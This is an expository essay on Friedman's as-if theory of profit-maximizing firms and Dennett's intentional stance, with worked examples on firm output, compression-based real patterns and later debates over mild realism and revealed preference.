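# Friedman's As-If Rationality and Dennett's Intentional Stance

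## What did Friedman and Dennett each propose?

Milton Friedman (1912–2006) was an American economist and Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) an American philosopher of mind. Each defended predicting behaviour by assuming that it is rational. Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), held that economists can predict what firms do by treating them as if they maximized their expected returns. Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), held that one can predict what a person, an animal or a chess computer will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Neither method requires knowing how the firm, person, animal or computer works inside. Some arguments about the risks of advanced AI similarly start from what a rational agent would do and conclude that a capable AI system will do the same. Friedman and Dennett differ on what justifies such a conclusion, partly because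 they began from different problems.

The standard formal account of rational choice is expected utility theory. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of choosing whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it keeps a walker dry but encumbered in any weather, which is worth 5. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. Carrying it therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a walker who maximizes expected utility carries it. The sizes of the values matter as well as their order. If being dry but encumbered is worth 4, being wet 2 and being dry and free 8, the walker ranks the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella now has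 an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for carrying it, so the walker leaves it.

One can use this theory to advise people how to choose, to describe how they do choose, or just to predict their choices without claiming to describe their psychology. Friedman wanted to use it for prediction.

Economists can try to infer what people value from what they do, without asking them. A shopper who could afford either apples or pears and takes the apples shows a preference for apples. A preference ordering inferred from choices alone is called a revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003), economists have tried and failed to define preference entirely in terms of choice. One difficulty is that the same choice can fit different preferences, depending on what the person believes. A walker who leaves an umbrella at home may not mind getting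 wet, or may be sure that it won't rain.

In the philosophy of science, instrumentalism is the view that a theory is a tool for prediction and need not describe what exists. Realism here is the view that the beliefs, desires or preferences we attribute to a system exist and are not merely useful fictions. An instrumentalist can use the phrase "prefers to stay dry" to predict what the walker will do without taking a view on whether the walker actually has that preference.

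### Friedman and the businessmen who did not calculate

Marginal cost is what it costs a firm to produce one more unit, and marginal revenue is what that unit adds to its income. In the textbook theory, a firm expands until the two are equal, because each extra unit brings in more than it costs before that point and less after it. In the 1930s and 1940s, several economists asked businessmen whether they did this, and the answers did not fit the theory well.

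*The Marginalist Controversy* (Mongin, 1997) describes two surveys of firms. In 1939 the Oxford economists R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch published the replies of an unrepresentative sample of 38 firms. A high proportion set prices by "full cost", estimating their average cost at some normal level of output and adding a percentage margin. Hall and Hitch argued that producers could not know their demand or marginal revenue curves, so a rule of thumb like this would maximise profit only by accident. In 1946 the American economist Richard Lester asked companies how they reacted when their labour costs rose relative to those of competitors. They most often mentioned improving efficiency, then labour-saving devices, then greater sales efforts, then changes to the price or quality of the product. Cutting output and employment, the central adjustment in the competitive model, came last. Lester concluded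 that the whole marginal theory was in doubt.

Fritz Machlup defended the theory in the same year, criticising the questionnaires as unrepresentative and ambiguous. He also argued that the replies counted only against the crudest textbook model, and that the theory was meant to predict the direction in which output, prices and employment move after a change. Mongin observes that this last defence was weaker than it looks, since some of the unfavourable evidence concerned exactly such movements.

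Friedman generalized Machlup's methodological point. He complained that both sides had argued over whether businessmen consult schedules of marginal cost and marginal revenue, when they should have asked whether the theory's predictions come true. In his view, asking businessmen how they decide tests an economic theory about as well as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long tests a theory of longevity. He was not entirely fair to Lester, as he partly admits in a footnote. Lester had also cited evidence on how employment responded to changes in American minimum wages, which only one of the replies in the controversy mentioned.

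Friedman's argument for ignoring the "realism" of assumptions starts with falling bodies. The formula s = ½gt² gives the distance a body falls in a vacuum in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A compact ball dropped from a roof follows the formula closely, but a feather does not, although air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch in both cases. The only way to tell whether that pressure is close enough to zero is to try the formula on the ball and the feather, which already tests the formula by its predictions. Users of the formula do need a statement of the circumstances in which it works, and Friedman counted that statement as part of the hypothesis.

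Friedman then turned to cases that look like purposeful behaviour. The leaves on a tree are positioned as if each sought the most sunlight it could get, given its neighbours, and knew the physics needed to find it. Leaves know no physics and cannot move from place to place, but the hypothesis is meant to predict how densely they grow on different sides of the tree, and it does that well. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he were very quickly working out the angles from complicated formulas. If asked to explain himself, the player may mention a lucky rabbit's foot, and a businessman may say that he prices at average cost. Friedman thought one answer was about as helpful as the other. Over a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they were rationally seeking to maximize their expected returns and had "full knowledge of the data needed to succeed". An as-if hypothesis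 like this one matches behaviour to what a rational maximizer would do, without implying that any maximizing takes place.

Friedman did not set his method out as a recipe, but one can assemble it from the essay.

1. Choose an objective. For firms it is expected returns. Friedman preferred this term to "profits" because nobody can maximize in advance a profit that depends on luck. A firm chooses between uncertain prospects, and one may rank these by expected utility or by the average amount of money they would bring in, which he thought suited firms better.
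2. Write down the constraints, such as the firm's costs and the demand for its product, and assume that the firm knows them.
3. Solve for the maximum, the point at which marginal cost and marginal revenue are equal for every line of action open to the firm.
4. Compare the solution with what happens, but only within the class of phenomena that the hypothesis is meant to predict.

The fourth step matters most. For the leaves, the class of phenomena is their density, so the fact that leaves have not been to school does not refute the hypothesis. For a theory of the firm, it might be how output and price respond to a tax. The prediction can also be about the past. If the theory implies that something happened in 1906, the economist can test it against records he has not yet looked at. Deciding which real thing corresponds to which item in the model takes judgement, which Friedman did not think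 could be reduced to rules. For example, someone drawing a demand curve can treat a chalk mark as a line, but the manufacturer who has to replace the chalk must treat the same mark as a solid.

### Dennett and the question of what a belief is

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett asked what it is to have a belief and described two opposing answers. Take someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge. On one view, this is a plain fact about the person's brain, like being infected with a virus, and a good enough physiologist could in principle find it there. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, like whether someone has style. Dennett drew on both views, holding that belief is an objective matter but that one can detect it only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction and seeing how well it works.

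Dennett called the strategy the intentional stance. "Intentional" here is a philosophers' term, which Dennett and Haugeland explain in *Intentionality* (1987) as "aboutness", the way a belief can be about icebergs. It has little to do with doing things on purpose.

The intentional stance is one of three that Dennett first presented in the 1971 paper, using the example of someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. The physical stance means predicting a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In principle, the player could trace the electrical effects of a keystroke through the machine to the printed reply, but this would be hopeless in practice. The physical stance is the obvious choice for simpler things, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. People also use it to predict breakdowns, as when someone notices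 that the computer has no power.

The design stance means predicting a system's behavior by assuming it works the way its makers, or evolution, shaped it to work. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at where the alarm hand points, without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. The player who took this stance would predict the chess program's moves by tracing through its instructions. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

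That leaves the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it ought to believe, want and do. The player asks what the best move would be, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the computer has about the position, and expects that move. This is much less work than following the program, but riskier. Like a prediction from the design stance, the prediction fails if the machine breaks, but it also fails if the machine works perfectly and its program plays badly. Dennett called something an intentional system if predictions of this kind succeed reliably and over a wide range of its behaviour.

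All of this depends on ascribing the right beliefs and desires, and *True Believers* gives rules for doing so. The basic rule for beliefs is to ascribe those that the system ought to have, given its situation. In practice, this means ascribing all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. The truths must be relevant because people don't form beliefs about everything they could find out. For example, a person in a crowded room could easily find out the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, but has no use for the figure and so forms no belief about it. Dennett conceded that the rule ascribes a little too much, because people forget things, and that it leaves out false beliefs.

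A false belief needs a special explanation, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. Suppose someone believes a false rumour because they believe that Jones passed it on, that Jones is usually right, and that Jones did not mean to deceive them. All three of those beliefs may be true. The error came earlier, perhaps through a misperception or a lie told to Jones, and the person reasoned sensibly from what they believed.

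Dennett treats desires the same way. An interpreter ascribes the desires the system ought to have, starting, for people, with basic ones such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The interpreter then adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to these. A strange or self-destructive desire needs a special explanation, as a false belief does.

Dennett's rule is to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as circumstances dictate. A perfect reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes a contradiction. No real creature is like that, but the predictor needs only the inferences that matter at the moment. Dennett's 1971 example is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at a hole on the left and cheese on the right. We expect the mouse to go right because we assume that it sees the cat, wants to avoid it, and can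 put the two together. Without the last assumption, the mouse might believe there is a cat on the left, dread cats, and go left anyway, so we could not use the beliefs we ascribed to it to predict what it would do.

Dennett noted that when a prediction of this kind fails, people rarely conclude straight away that the other person is irrational. They first suppose that the person didn't hear or see something, or cares about something different from what they had thought.

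### One firm, two predictions

The two procedures often give the same answer, and they differ only when somebody makes a mistake. For example, a firm might sell in a market too large for it to affect the price, and spend 10q + q² to make q units. Each unit costs more than the one before, with the 20th costing 49 and the 21st costing 51. At a price of 50, the firm gains by making the 20th unit but would lose money on the 21st. More generally, marginal cost is 10 + 2q and marginal revenue is the price p, so the best output is (p − 10)/2, which is 20 units at a price of 50 and 25 at a price of 60.

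Suppose the price rises from 50 to 60. The manager must set the week's output in advance and has seen only the old price.

| Output | Profit if the price is 50 | Profit if the price is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 600 |
| 25 | 375 | 625 |

Following Friedman's procedure, an economist takes the firm's objective (profit) and constraints (the cost formula and a price of 60), assumes that the firm knows them, and predicts 25. The prediction does not depend on what the manager has read.

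A predictor who adopts the intentional stance assumes that the manager wants profit, as she ought to, and knows her costs from years of dealing with them. She has seen a price of 50 and has not yet been in a position to learn that it is now 60, so the predictor ascribes to her the false belief that the price is 50. The special story that explains this error is that she read a genuine price list that has since gone out of date. A rational agent who believes the price is 50 makes 20 units, so the predictor expects 20 until the manager learns the new price. The prediction then becomes 25, and the two methods agree.

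Her mistake costs her 25, or 4 per cent of the possible profit, because she earns 600 where she could have earned 625. With this cost formula the loss is the square of the error in output, which is 5² here. If she had believed the price to be 55, she would have lost only 6.25. Friedman's question about the class of phenomena therefore matters even in so small a case. An economist who used the hypothesis to predict the firm's profit would be about 4 per cent too high and might call it a success, but one who used it to predict output would be 25 per cent too high. Whether the hypothesis "works" for this week depends on which of the two it was meant to predict.

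The predictions differ because Friedman's method ascribes full information, while Dennett's ascribes the information that the system has had a chance to pick up. In 1971 Dennett explicitly included misinformation. Economists have a practical reason for preferring full information. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if people know all the relevant facts, their beliefs match the facts, so the theorist need not ask what they believe. Predicting 25 requires only the cost formula and today's price, while predicting 20 also requires knowing what information reached the manager. Friedman's method is therefore simpler here by his own measure, which counts a theory as simpler the less one has to know before using it.

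An economist can drop the assumption. Suppose the manager has heard a rumour and thinks prices of 50 and 60 are equally likely. Her expected price is then 55, and the output that maximizes her expected returns is 22.5. Friedman's wording allows this, since he spoke of expected returns and of choices between uncertain prospects. But the manager's output depends on the probabilities she herself assigns, however badly they fit the market, so the economist has to ask what she believes, much as Dennett would.

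Friedman and Dennett also treat the manager's own words differently. For Dennett, what a speaker sincerely says is normally the best evidence of what the speaker believes, so a predictor who is unsure whether she knows the new price can ask her. Friedman would not accept her account of how she sets output as a test of his hypothesis. He did allow that such answers can help an economist explain a failed prediction and form a new hypothesis, and "I thought it was still 50" would be very useful for that.

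Dennett's instructions are for predicting a particular object, such as one opponent or one mouse. Friedman's hypothesis is also about individual firms, but economists mostly want the combined result of many choices, and he thought the theory of competitive industries most useful where a common change affects a whole group of firms alike. Suppose a hundred firms have the same costs and five of them have missed the rise in price. Friedman's procedure predicts a total output of 2,500 units, and the actual total is 2,475. An error of 1 per cent would bother few economists, and finding out which five managers had fallen behind would hardly be worth the effort. But if all hundred firms rely on the same outdated price list, they make 2,000 units in total, and adding more firms does not reduce the error.

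## Does either of them say the rationality is really there?

Friedman's hypothesis was only that leaves grow as if they sought light. He compared it with a second account, in which sunlight helps leaves to grow, so more of them survive where there is more sun, and the tree ends up with the same arrangement without any leaf seeking anything. Friedman preferred the second account because it belongs to a more general theory, which covers many other facts and which observation could have contradicted in many more ways, but hasn't. He denied that he preferred it for its more "realistic" assumptions, though his preference can look like an admission that the truth about leaves matters. He did not know exactly where the as-if hypothesis would fail, but he expected that to depend on things like the kind of tree and the soil, and not on whether leaves can do mathematics.

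Elsewhere in the essay Friedman sounds less detached, as when he writes that theories pick out the forces that matter most for a class of phenomena. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, separates two uses of "as if" that the essay mixes up. A ball dropped from a roof falls as if gravity were the only force acting on it. Gravity is real, and the fiction is that nothing else acts on the ball. Leaves grow as if they were seeking light, but the seeking itself is a fiction. Profit maximization could be either kind. Managers may really want profit, as well as security or a good reputation, and the theory may isolate that motive as the formula for falling bodies isolates gravity. Or "maximizing" may only describe the output firms end up producing, whatever their managers wanted.

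Interpreters disagree about which of these Friedman meant. On the usual, instrumentalist reading, Dennett concludes from a successful prediction that the beliefs exist, while Friedman draws no such conclusion. Mäki rewrites the essay as a realist one, openly omitting the example of the leaves because it does not fit. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, calls Friedman a causal realist, someone who wants to discover the true mechanisms behind what we observe. Friedman would then be claiming more than Dennett, since the desire for profit would have to act on the firm much as gravity acts on the ball. *Milton Friedman's causal realist stance* (2018) objects that key passages of the essay seem incompatible with this reading. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, thinks that "realist or instrumentalist?" is the wrong question.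 On his reading, Friedman replaced whatever thinking managers really do with a calculation that has about the same effect, as physicists model an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid although they know that it consists of particles. Physicists can do this whatever they think about theories in general. Something real in the firm produces roughly the effect that the calculation would, but it need not be a calculation, and Friedman can leave open what it is.

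### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett did not like the choice between realism and instrumentalism either. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he complained that philosophers allow only two answers to the question of whether beliefs exist, and he set out to defend a position between them.

Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity. The centre of gravity of a loaded lorry is a point without size or weight, so nobody who took the lorry apart would find it. But the lorry tips over if it leans so far that this point is no longer above the area between its wheels. Critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, and Fred Dretske thought they were obviously real.

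Dennett replied that they are abstract objects, which are easy to invent. As an example, he defined "Dennett's lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It is defined as precisely as a centre of gravity but has no use, whereas a centre of gravity helps people describe real forces and predict their effects. Dennett was interested in this difference and set aside the general question of whether abstract objects exist. He wanted to show that beliefs are real in the same sense as centres of gravity.

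### The bar-code test

Prediction works only if there is some pattern to exploit, so Dennett asked when a pattern is really there. He printed six small frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made every frame by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on across each row to form five black bars, and adding random noise, more in some frames than in others. The bars are almost perfect in the cleanest frame and invisible in the noisiest.

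Suppose someone wants to send one of the frames to a friend. The sender can always list the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits. If the frame has a pattern, a shorter description will do, such as "ten black, ten white and so on, except for dots 57 and 88". The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description much shorter than the series can reproduce it. Dennett adopted this idea and held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

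We can calculate how much noise a pattern can contain and still be real. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing nine wrong dots takes about 90, and the whole description stays far below 900 bits. With 25 per cent noise, as in two of Dennett's frames, about 225 dots are wrong. Listing them one at a time would take about 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 needed to send the whole frame. The best possible code for the exceptions needs fewer bits, on average about 900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the fraction of dots that are wrong.

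| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

The instruction for printing the bars adds a little to each figure. At 25 per cent noise, the description is still shorter than the listing, so the bars are a real pattern. At 50 per cent, the description is no shorter than the listing, which is what Dennett concluded about his noisiest frame, even though the same program produced it.

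An obvious cheat is to call the frames A to F and send a single letter. Dennett answered that the code must work for every possible frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the longest names would need as many bits as the listing.

The same data can contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on what the next dot will be. Jones bets on plain bars and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but each prediction takes him a lot of work. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones answers that his own pattern can't be an illusion, because he would have lost all his money betting on it if it were.

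Jones has a point. If he is right 75 per cent of the time and each bet wins or loses a pound, he gains 50 pence per bet on average, while Brown gains 90. But if Jones can place two bets while Brown is working out one, Jones earns more. Dennett concluded that both patterns are real and that the choice between them depends on how serious an error would be and how much effort a prediction is worth.

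### The Martians and the order for 500 shares

If the choice depends on the predictor, perhaps belief does too. Robert Nozick put an objection of this kind to Dennett, who answered it in *True Believers*. If Martians were good enough at physics, they could predict people particle by particle. They would see clouds of particles rather than brokers and bids, yet they could calculate days ahead which ink marks would appear as the closing figure of the Dow Jones index. They would no more need to ascribe beliefs to us than an engineer needs to ascribe them to a thermostat. We would then seem to be believers only to observers who can't predict us without ascribing beliefs.

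Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. They would still miss the pattern if they did not see that he could have moved his fingers differently or phrased the order differently, or that another broker could have placed it, and the market would have carried on in the same way. Similarly, understanding an engine requires realizing that many different devices could do the job of the spark plug.

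The Martians could presumably repeat their calculation for each way of placing the order and get the same result each time. But they would lack the short description that covers all the cases, which is that someone ordered 500 shares. They would be like a person who has an accurate list of the 900 dots but hasn't noticed the bars, and so doesn't know something true about the frame.

Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both observe a Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She repeats that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to work through a huge number of physical events, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. The human's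 success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

In *Real Patterns* Dennett used a simpler world, John Conway's Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next step, and otherwise it is off. This rule is all the physics there is, so anyone who applies it can predict every cell perfectly, as a Martian would.

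This rule produces larger shapes, such as the "glider", a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. In principle, one can build a chess-playing computer from gliders and similar parts. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across. Someone who knew that the cells formed a chess-playing computer could predict their behaviour by looking for White's best move. Calculating that behaviour cell by cell would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The chess prediction can go wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. The observer already knows every law governing the cells, so ignorance of the physics cannot explain why it is useful to treat the machine as a chess player.

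### Fodor, Davidson, Rorty and Churchland

Dennett called his view mild realism and placed it among those of four other philosophers. He thought they all accepted that we can predict people well by ascribing beliefs to them, but disagreed about why.

Jerry Fodor was the strongest realist of the five. He thought beliefs were structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. On his view, the pattern in behaviour is a blurred copy of a clean pattern in the brain, just as Dennett's frames came from a program that printed perfect bars and then added noise to them.

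Dennett showed that bars can also arise in nearly the opposite way. He began with a frame in which black dots clustered loosely around five positions. A program then repeatedly picked a vertical strip of three dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. The clusters sharpened until the frame looked much like a bar code, though no perfect bar code had existed at any stage. Dennett suspected that language does something similar to beliefs. What goes on in the brain is less definite than a sentence, but a speaker has to pick particular words, and the belief then looks as definite as those words. He illustrated this forced precision with a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many.

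Paul Churchland agreed with Dennett on this point but predicted that neuroscience would find a pattern so much better that people would stop thinking beliefs exist. Dennett thought this was possible but considered the prediction only a hunch. A sufficiently detailed description of the brain is bound to predict more than talk of beliefs does, but few people will want to use it if it is almost as long as a full list of the brain's states.

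Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only in the mind of the observer. Dennett asked how Rorty would then distinguish ascribing beliefs from astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. Dennett's own answer was that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns to others, but never by betting on them.

Donald Davidson came closest to Dennett. Both held that the reality of beliefs is nothing more than a pattern in what people do and say. But Davidson thought that two equally good interpretations of a person differ only as 32°F and 0°C do, which are the same temperature on different scales. Dennett thought the difference could be much more serious.

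### Ella

His example again has a Brown and a Jones, this time with rival accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, and both predict her behavior well. Suppose, for illustration, that each man makes a hundred predictions. They make the same prediction in ninety cases and are right in 85 of them. They disagree in the other ten, and each is right in five, so each man gets 90 right in total.

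In one of the ten cases, Brown expects Ella to take her own life, Jones does not, and Brown is right. Dennett denied that this must make Brown's account of her mind the better one. Jones had always expected some errors and can count this as one of them, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Evidence from her last moments would favour Brown, and a detailed study of her brain might have done so earlier. But anyone who uses such details has moved to the design stance or the physical stance, and Brown and Jones had both agreed to ignore those details so that they could make predictions in practice.

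On Dennett's view, two different systems of belief could fit the same person, each of them a real pattern, and no further fact would settle which beliefs she really had. He still rejected interpretations that can be defended only with absurd stories, for instance that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil and so did not think the gun was loaded.

The argument works only if the ten disagreements have no pattern. If Brown were always right about serious matters and Jones about dinner, anyone could combine the two accounts into a better one. Dennett claimed only that there need not be a pattern like this. In 1981 he had called the problem "practically negligible" for human beings, citing a comparison that the computer scientist John McCarthy made with secret codes. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings both make sense, and a person's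 behavior is like a very long message. Dennett's theory therefore allows a case like Ella's, but he gave little reason to expect many of them. With a virus, even one such case is impossible, since a patient either has it or does not.

### What a believer needs inside

In *True Believers*, to have a belief is to be a system whose behaviour people predict best by ascribing that belief to it. Dennett argued that this test still puts a "severe constraint" on the system's internal makeup, because few kinds of machinery could produce the right behaviour.

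Dennett started with a thermostat. One might say it has half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But nothing in the device is specific to heat, and if someone connected it to different equipment, it could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. It gets an eye to recognize shivering people and an ear to hear their complaints. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. All this takes a great deal of extra machinery. It also gives the inner states a larger role, because the device now has several ways to conclude that the room is cold and several uses for that conclusion.

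Each improvement makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room. Eventually nobody can think of another setting where it would work, and if someone moved it, it would detect the change and adjust. At that stage Dennett was willing to say that it had beliefs about heat and about that specific room. He did not think the beliefs appeared at any particular step.

The constraint is on how rich the machinery is and how closely it is tied to its surroundings. Whether it contains anything like Fodor's inner sentences is a separate question, and Dennett warned against confusing the two. He thought the pattern in people's behaviour was beyond doubt, and that a matching pattern in their brains was a reasonable guess. The best argument for the guess was that a small increase in what a system must handle, say 10 per cent more words, can make its design many times more complicated. The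 brain copes with this somehow, and human language is the only known system of representation that does. Dennett thought this made an inner language worth looking for, though not certain to exist.

Friedman has no comparable argument, and his examples show why. The leaf hypothesis predicts only the density of leaves, which simple growth towards a tree's sunny side can produce. We can learn little about the inside of a tree from success over such a narrow range. Dennett also applied the intentional stance to trees, advising gardeners in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". But he put such cases at the bottom of a scale with people at the top, whereas Friedman treated the idea that leaves know anything as simply false and irrelevant to his purpose.

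### Is a profit-maximizing firm a real pattern?

Friedman came close to Dennett's test almost forty years before *Real Patterns*. He noted that one could replace the leaf hypothesis with an endless list of rules, giving one leaf density for a tree in an open field, another for a tree on the northern slope of a hill in a forest, and so on. "Leaves seek sunlight" summarizes the whole list more compactly. By Dennett's standard, that makes the pattern in leaf density real. It doesn't show that leaves know any physics, since the theory of passive growth captures the same pattern without mentioning knowledge and explains other things too.

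Dennett counted economic models of this kind among the oversimplifications that may be attractive despite a high error rate. His examples included treating people in markets as perfectly rational, selfish and fully informed, and speaking of single genes "for" inherited traits. He was not denying that such models capture something, since he considered Jones's bars real, and they also had a high error rate.

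The hundred firms described earlier provide a test of the as-if model. After the price rises to 60, ninety-five of them make 25 units and five, whose managers missed the news, make 20. Listing a hundred outputs between 0 and 31 takes 500 bits. Identifying the five exceptions takes about 27 bits, and stating the cost formula, the price and the rule "maximize profit" does not take much more. The as-if model easily passes because it describes the outputs in far fewer bits than the list does.

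If all hundred managers rely on the old price list, the same model is wrong about every firm. The natural fix is to assume that each firm maximizes profit at a price of 50. For a single week, "every firm makes 20" would be shorter, but over many weeks with different prices, the maximizing rule shortens the description far more. The 50 in this rule is now the price the managers believe in, not the market price. When people's mistakes are widespread and regular, an economist looking for a shorter description will move from Friedman's procedure to Dennett's.

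More than one description can pass the test. If firms that add a fixed margin to their average cost end up close to the profit-maximizing price, then "they maximize profit" and "they add a margin" both shorten the record, and both are real patterns, like those of Jones and Brown. The businessmen Hall and Hitch surveyed could therefore have been right about their own methods, and the economists' pattern could still be real.

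An intentional system must also be predictable over a wide range of its behaviour. A model of output and price covers only a small part of what a manager does, whereas the intentional stance has to cover what she reads, whom she telephones and what she says when someone asks about the price. An as-if model can therefore capture a real pattern in a market without showing that any firm in it has the goal of maximizing profit. The philosopher Don Ross has nevertheless built an account of economics on real patterns.

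### Are there too many real patterns?

Mild realism may count too many patterns as real. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, starts from simple arithmetic. We can subtract any pattern from any set of data of the same length and call the remainder noise. The data then consist of that pattern plus that noise, so every set of data contains every pattern of that length.

Scientists find several patterns in the height of the sea surface. On the largest scale, the surface is about 20 kilometres further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. On a smaller scale, it is some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because gravity is uneven. It is also about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, which oceanographers attribute to factors such as tides, currents and the density of the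 water. When scientists pick out one of these patterns, they treat the others as noise. McAllister finds no criterion that separates real patterns from spurious ones, and concludes that if any are real, all are.

The compression test excludes many of these candidates. If someone subtracts a random string from a bar-code frame, describing the string and the remainder takes more bits than the frame itself. A great many patterns remain, but Dennett had already accepted that several could be equally real. McAllister's argument is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to conclude, because an ascription predicts well, that it describes what the system believes and that the rival ascription is false.

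Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, offers a way to compare patterns by adding the length of a model to the number of bits needed to correct its errors. The example is the 16-digit string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, correcting each wrong digit takes one bit and the instruction to repeat takes none.

| Model | Length | Errors | Total |
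|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Give the whole string | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The second model comes out ahead, but a model outside the comparison does even better. Repeating 01101110 twice reproduces the string exactly, for a total of 8. Under Dennett's definition, that pattern was there whether or not anyone had thought of it. There is no general procedure for finding the shortest description of a string, so in general nobody can be sure that a better one doesn't exist.

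Once the code is fixed, how much a model shortens the data, if at all, is thus a matter of fact. People may still reasonably prefer a worse model because it is easier to use. Keeping these two questions apart makes mild realism consistent and leaves Jones and Brown little to argue about. But it is realism about patterns in data. Gładziejewski applies it to perception and accepts that a brain in a vat, fed the same signals as an ordinary brain, would find the same patterns in them, however different their source. Likewise, the output figures of the hundred firms would compress equally well whether the managers had calculated their marginal costs or copied a neighbour who happened to get it right.

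The philosopher Tyler Millhouse proposed a stricter criterion in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). As the Santa Fe Institute summarizes it, the more complex the interpretation needed to read a pattern into a system, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The institute gives the example of brain scans, where interpreting the measurements can create patterns that were never there, as happened in a scan of a dead salmon.

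This criterion can separate cases that look the same from outside. Anyone who claims that a manager calculates marginal cost and marginal revenue has to say what in her notes or her head stands for each. This is easy if the manager keeps a spreadsheet with a column for each. For another manager, who copies her neighbour, it would take a long and contrived story, so by Millhouse's criterion she is not calculating them, even if her output is perfect. Her output needs hardly any interpretation, though, and the pattern in it remains as real as before. To tell the two managers apart, an economist would have to look at how they reach their decisions, which Friedman thought unnecessary for testing his hypothesis.

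## Can economic models be read as the intentional stance?

Don Ross, who runs economic experiments, holds that economists have been taking the intentional stance all along. His case began as a reply to Alexander Rosenberg, who thought that economics was closer to mathematics than to an empirical science because economists judge one another's work by strict standards that do not come from discoveries about the world. Ross (1995), in *Real Patterns and the Ontological Foundations of Microeconomics*, answered that economics is empirical but that most philosophers had misidentified its subject. Ross (2025), in *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, still argues that the intentional stance is the best defence of how mainstream microeconomists work, and adds that philosophers can learn about the stance by watching economists use it.

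### Carol goes to work

In *Varieties of Paternalism and the Heterogeneity of Utility Structures*, the economist Glenn Harrison and Ross give the example of Carol, who goes to work because she believes that she will get paid and prefers the money to a day off. They think this explanation can be true even if neither the belief nor the preference is a particular state of her brain. On their account, a preference is a relation between Carol, her surroundings and the people who ascribe it to her. They call such states "virtual" and hold that being virtual is a way of being real.

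An ascription can still be wrong. Suppose Carol has just won the lottery and no longer needs her pay, but would be ashamed to leave a colleague with a half-finished project. An economist who knows neither fact predicts that she will go to work, and is right only because the two facts have opposite effects on her decision. He will discover his mistake when the project ends, or when he tries to explain why she no longer starts new ones. In other cases, there may be no fact about which ascription is right, such as whether Carol finishes projects because she is conscientious or because she fears for her reputation. Dennett made a similar point about Ella.

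Ross partly shares Friedman's lack of interest in how people reach their decisions. If a tax leads a hundred managers to the same choice for a hundred different reasons, an economist who studies only that choice can treat them all alike. But Harrison and Ross expect different ways of deciding to lead eventually to different choices, so economists need psychology to tell when the differences will matter. Unlike Friedman, they count what people say as part of the behaviour that an ascription has to fit.

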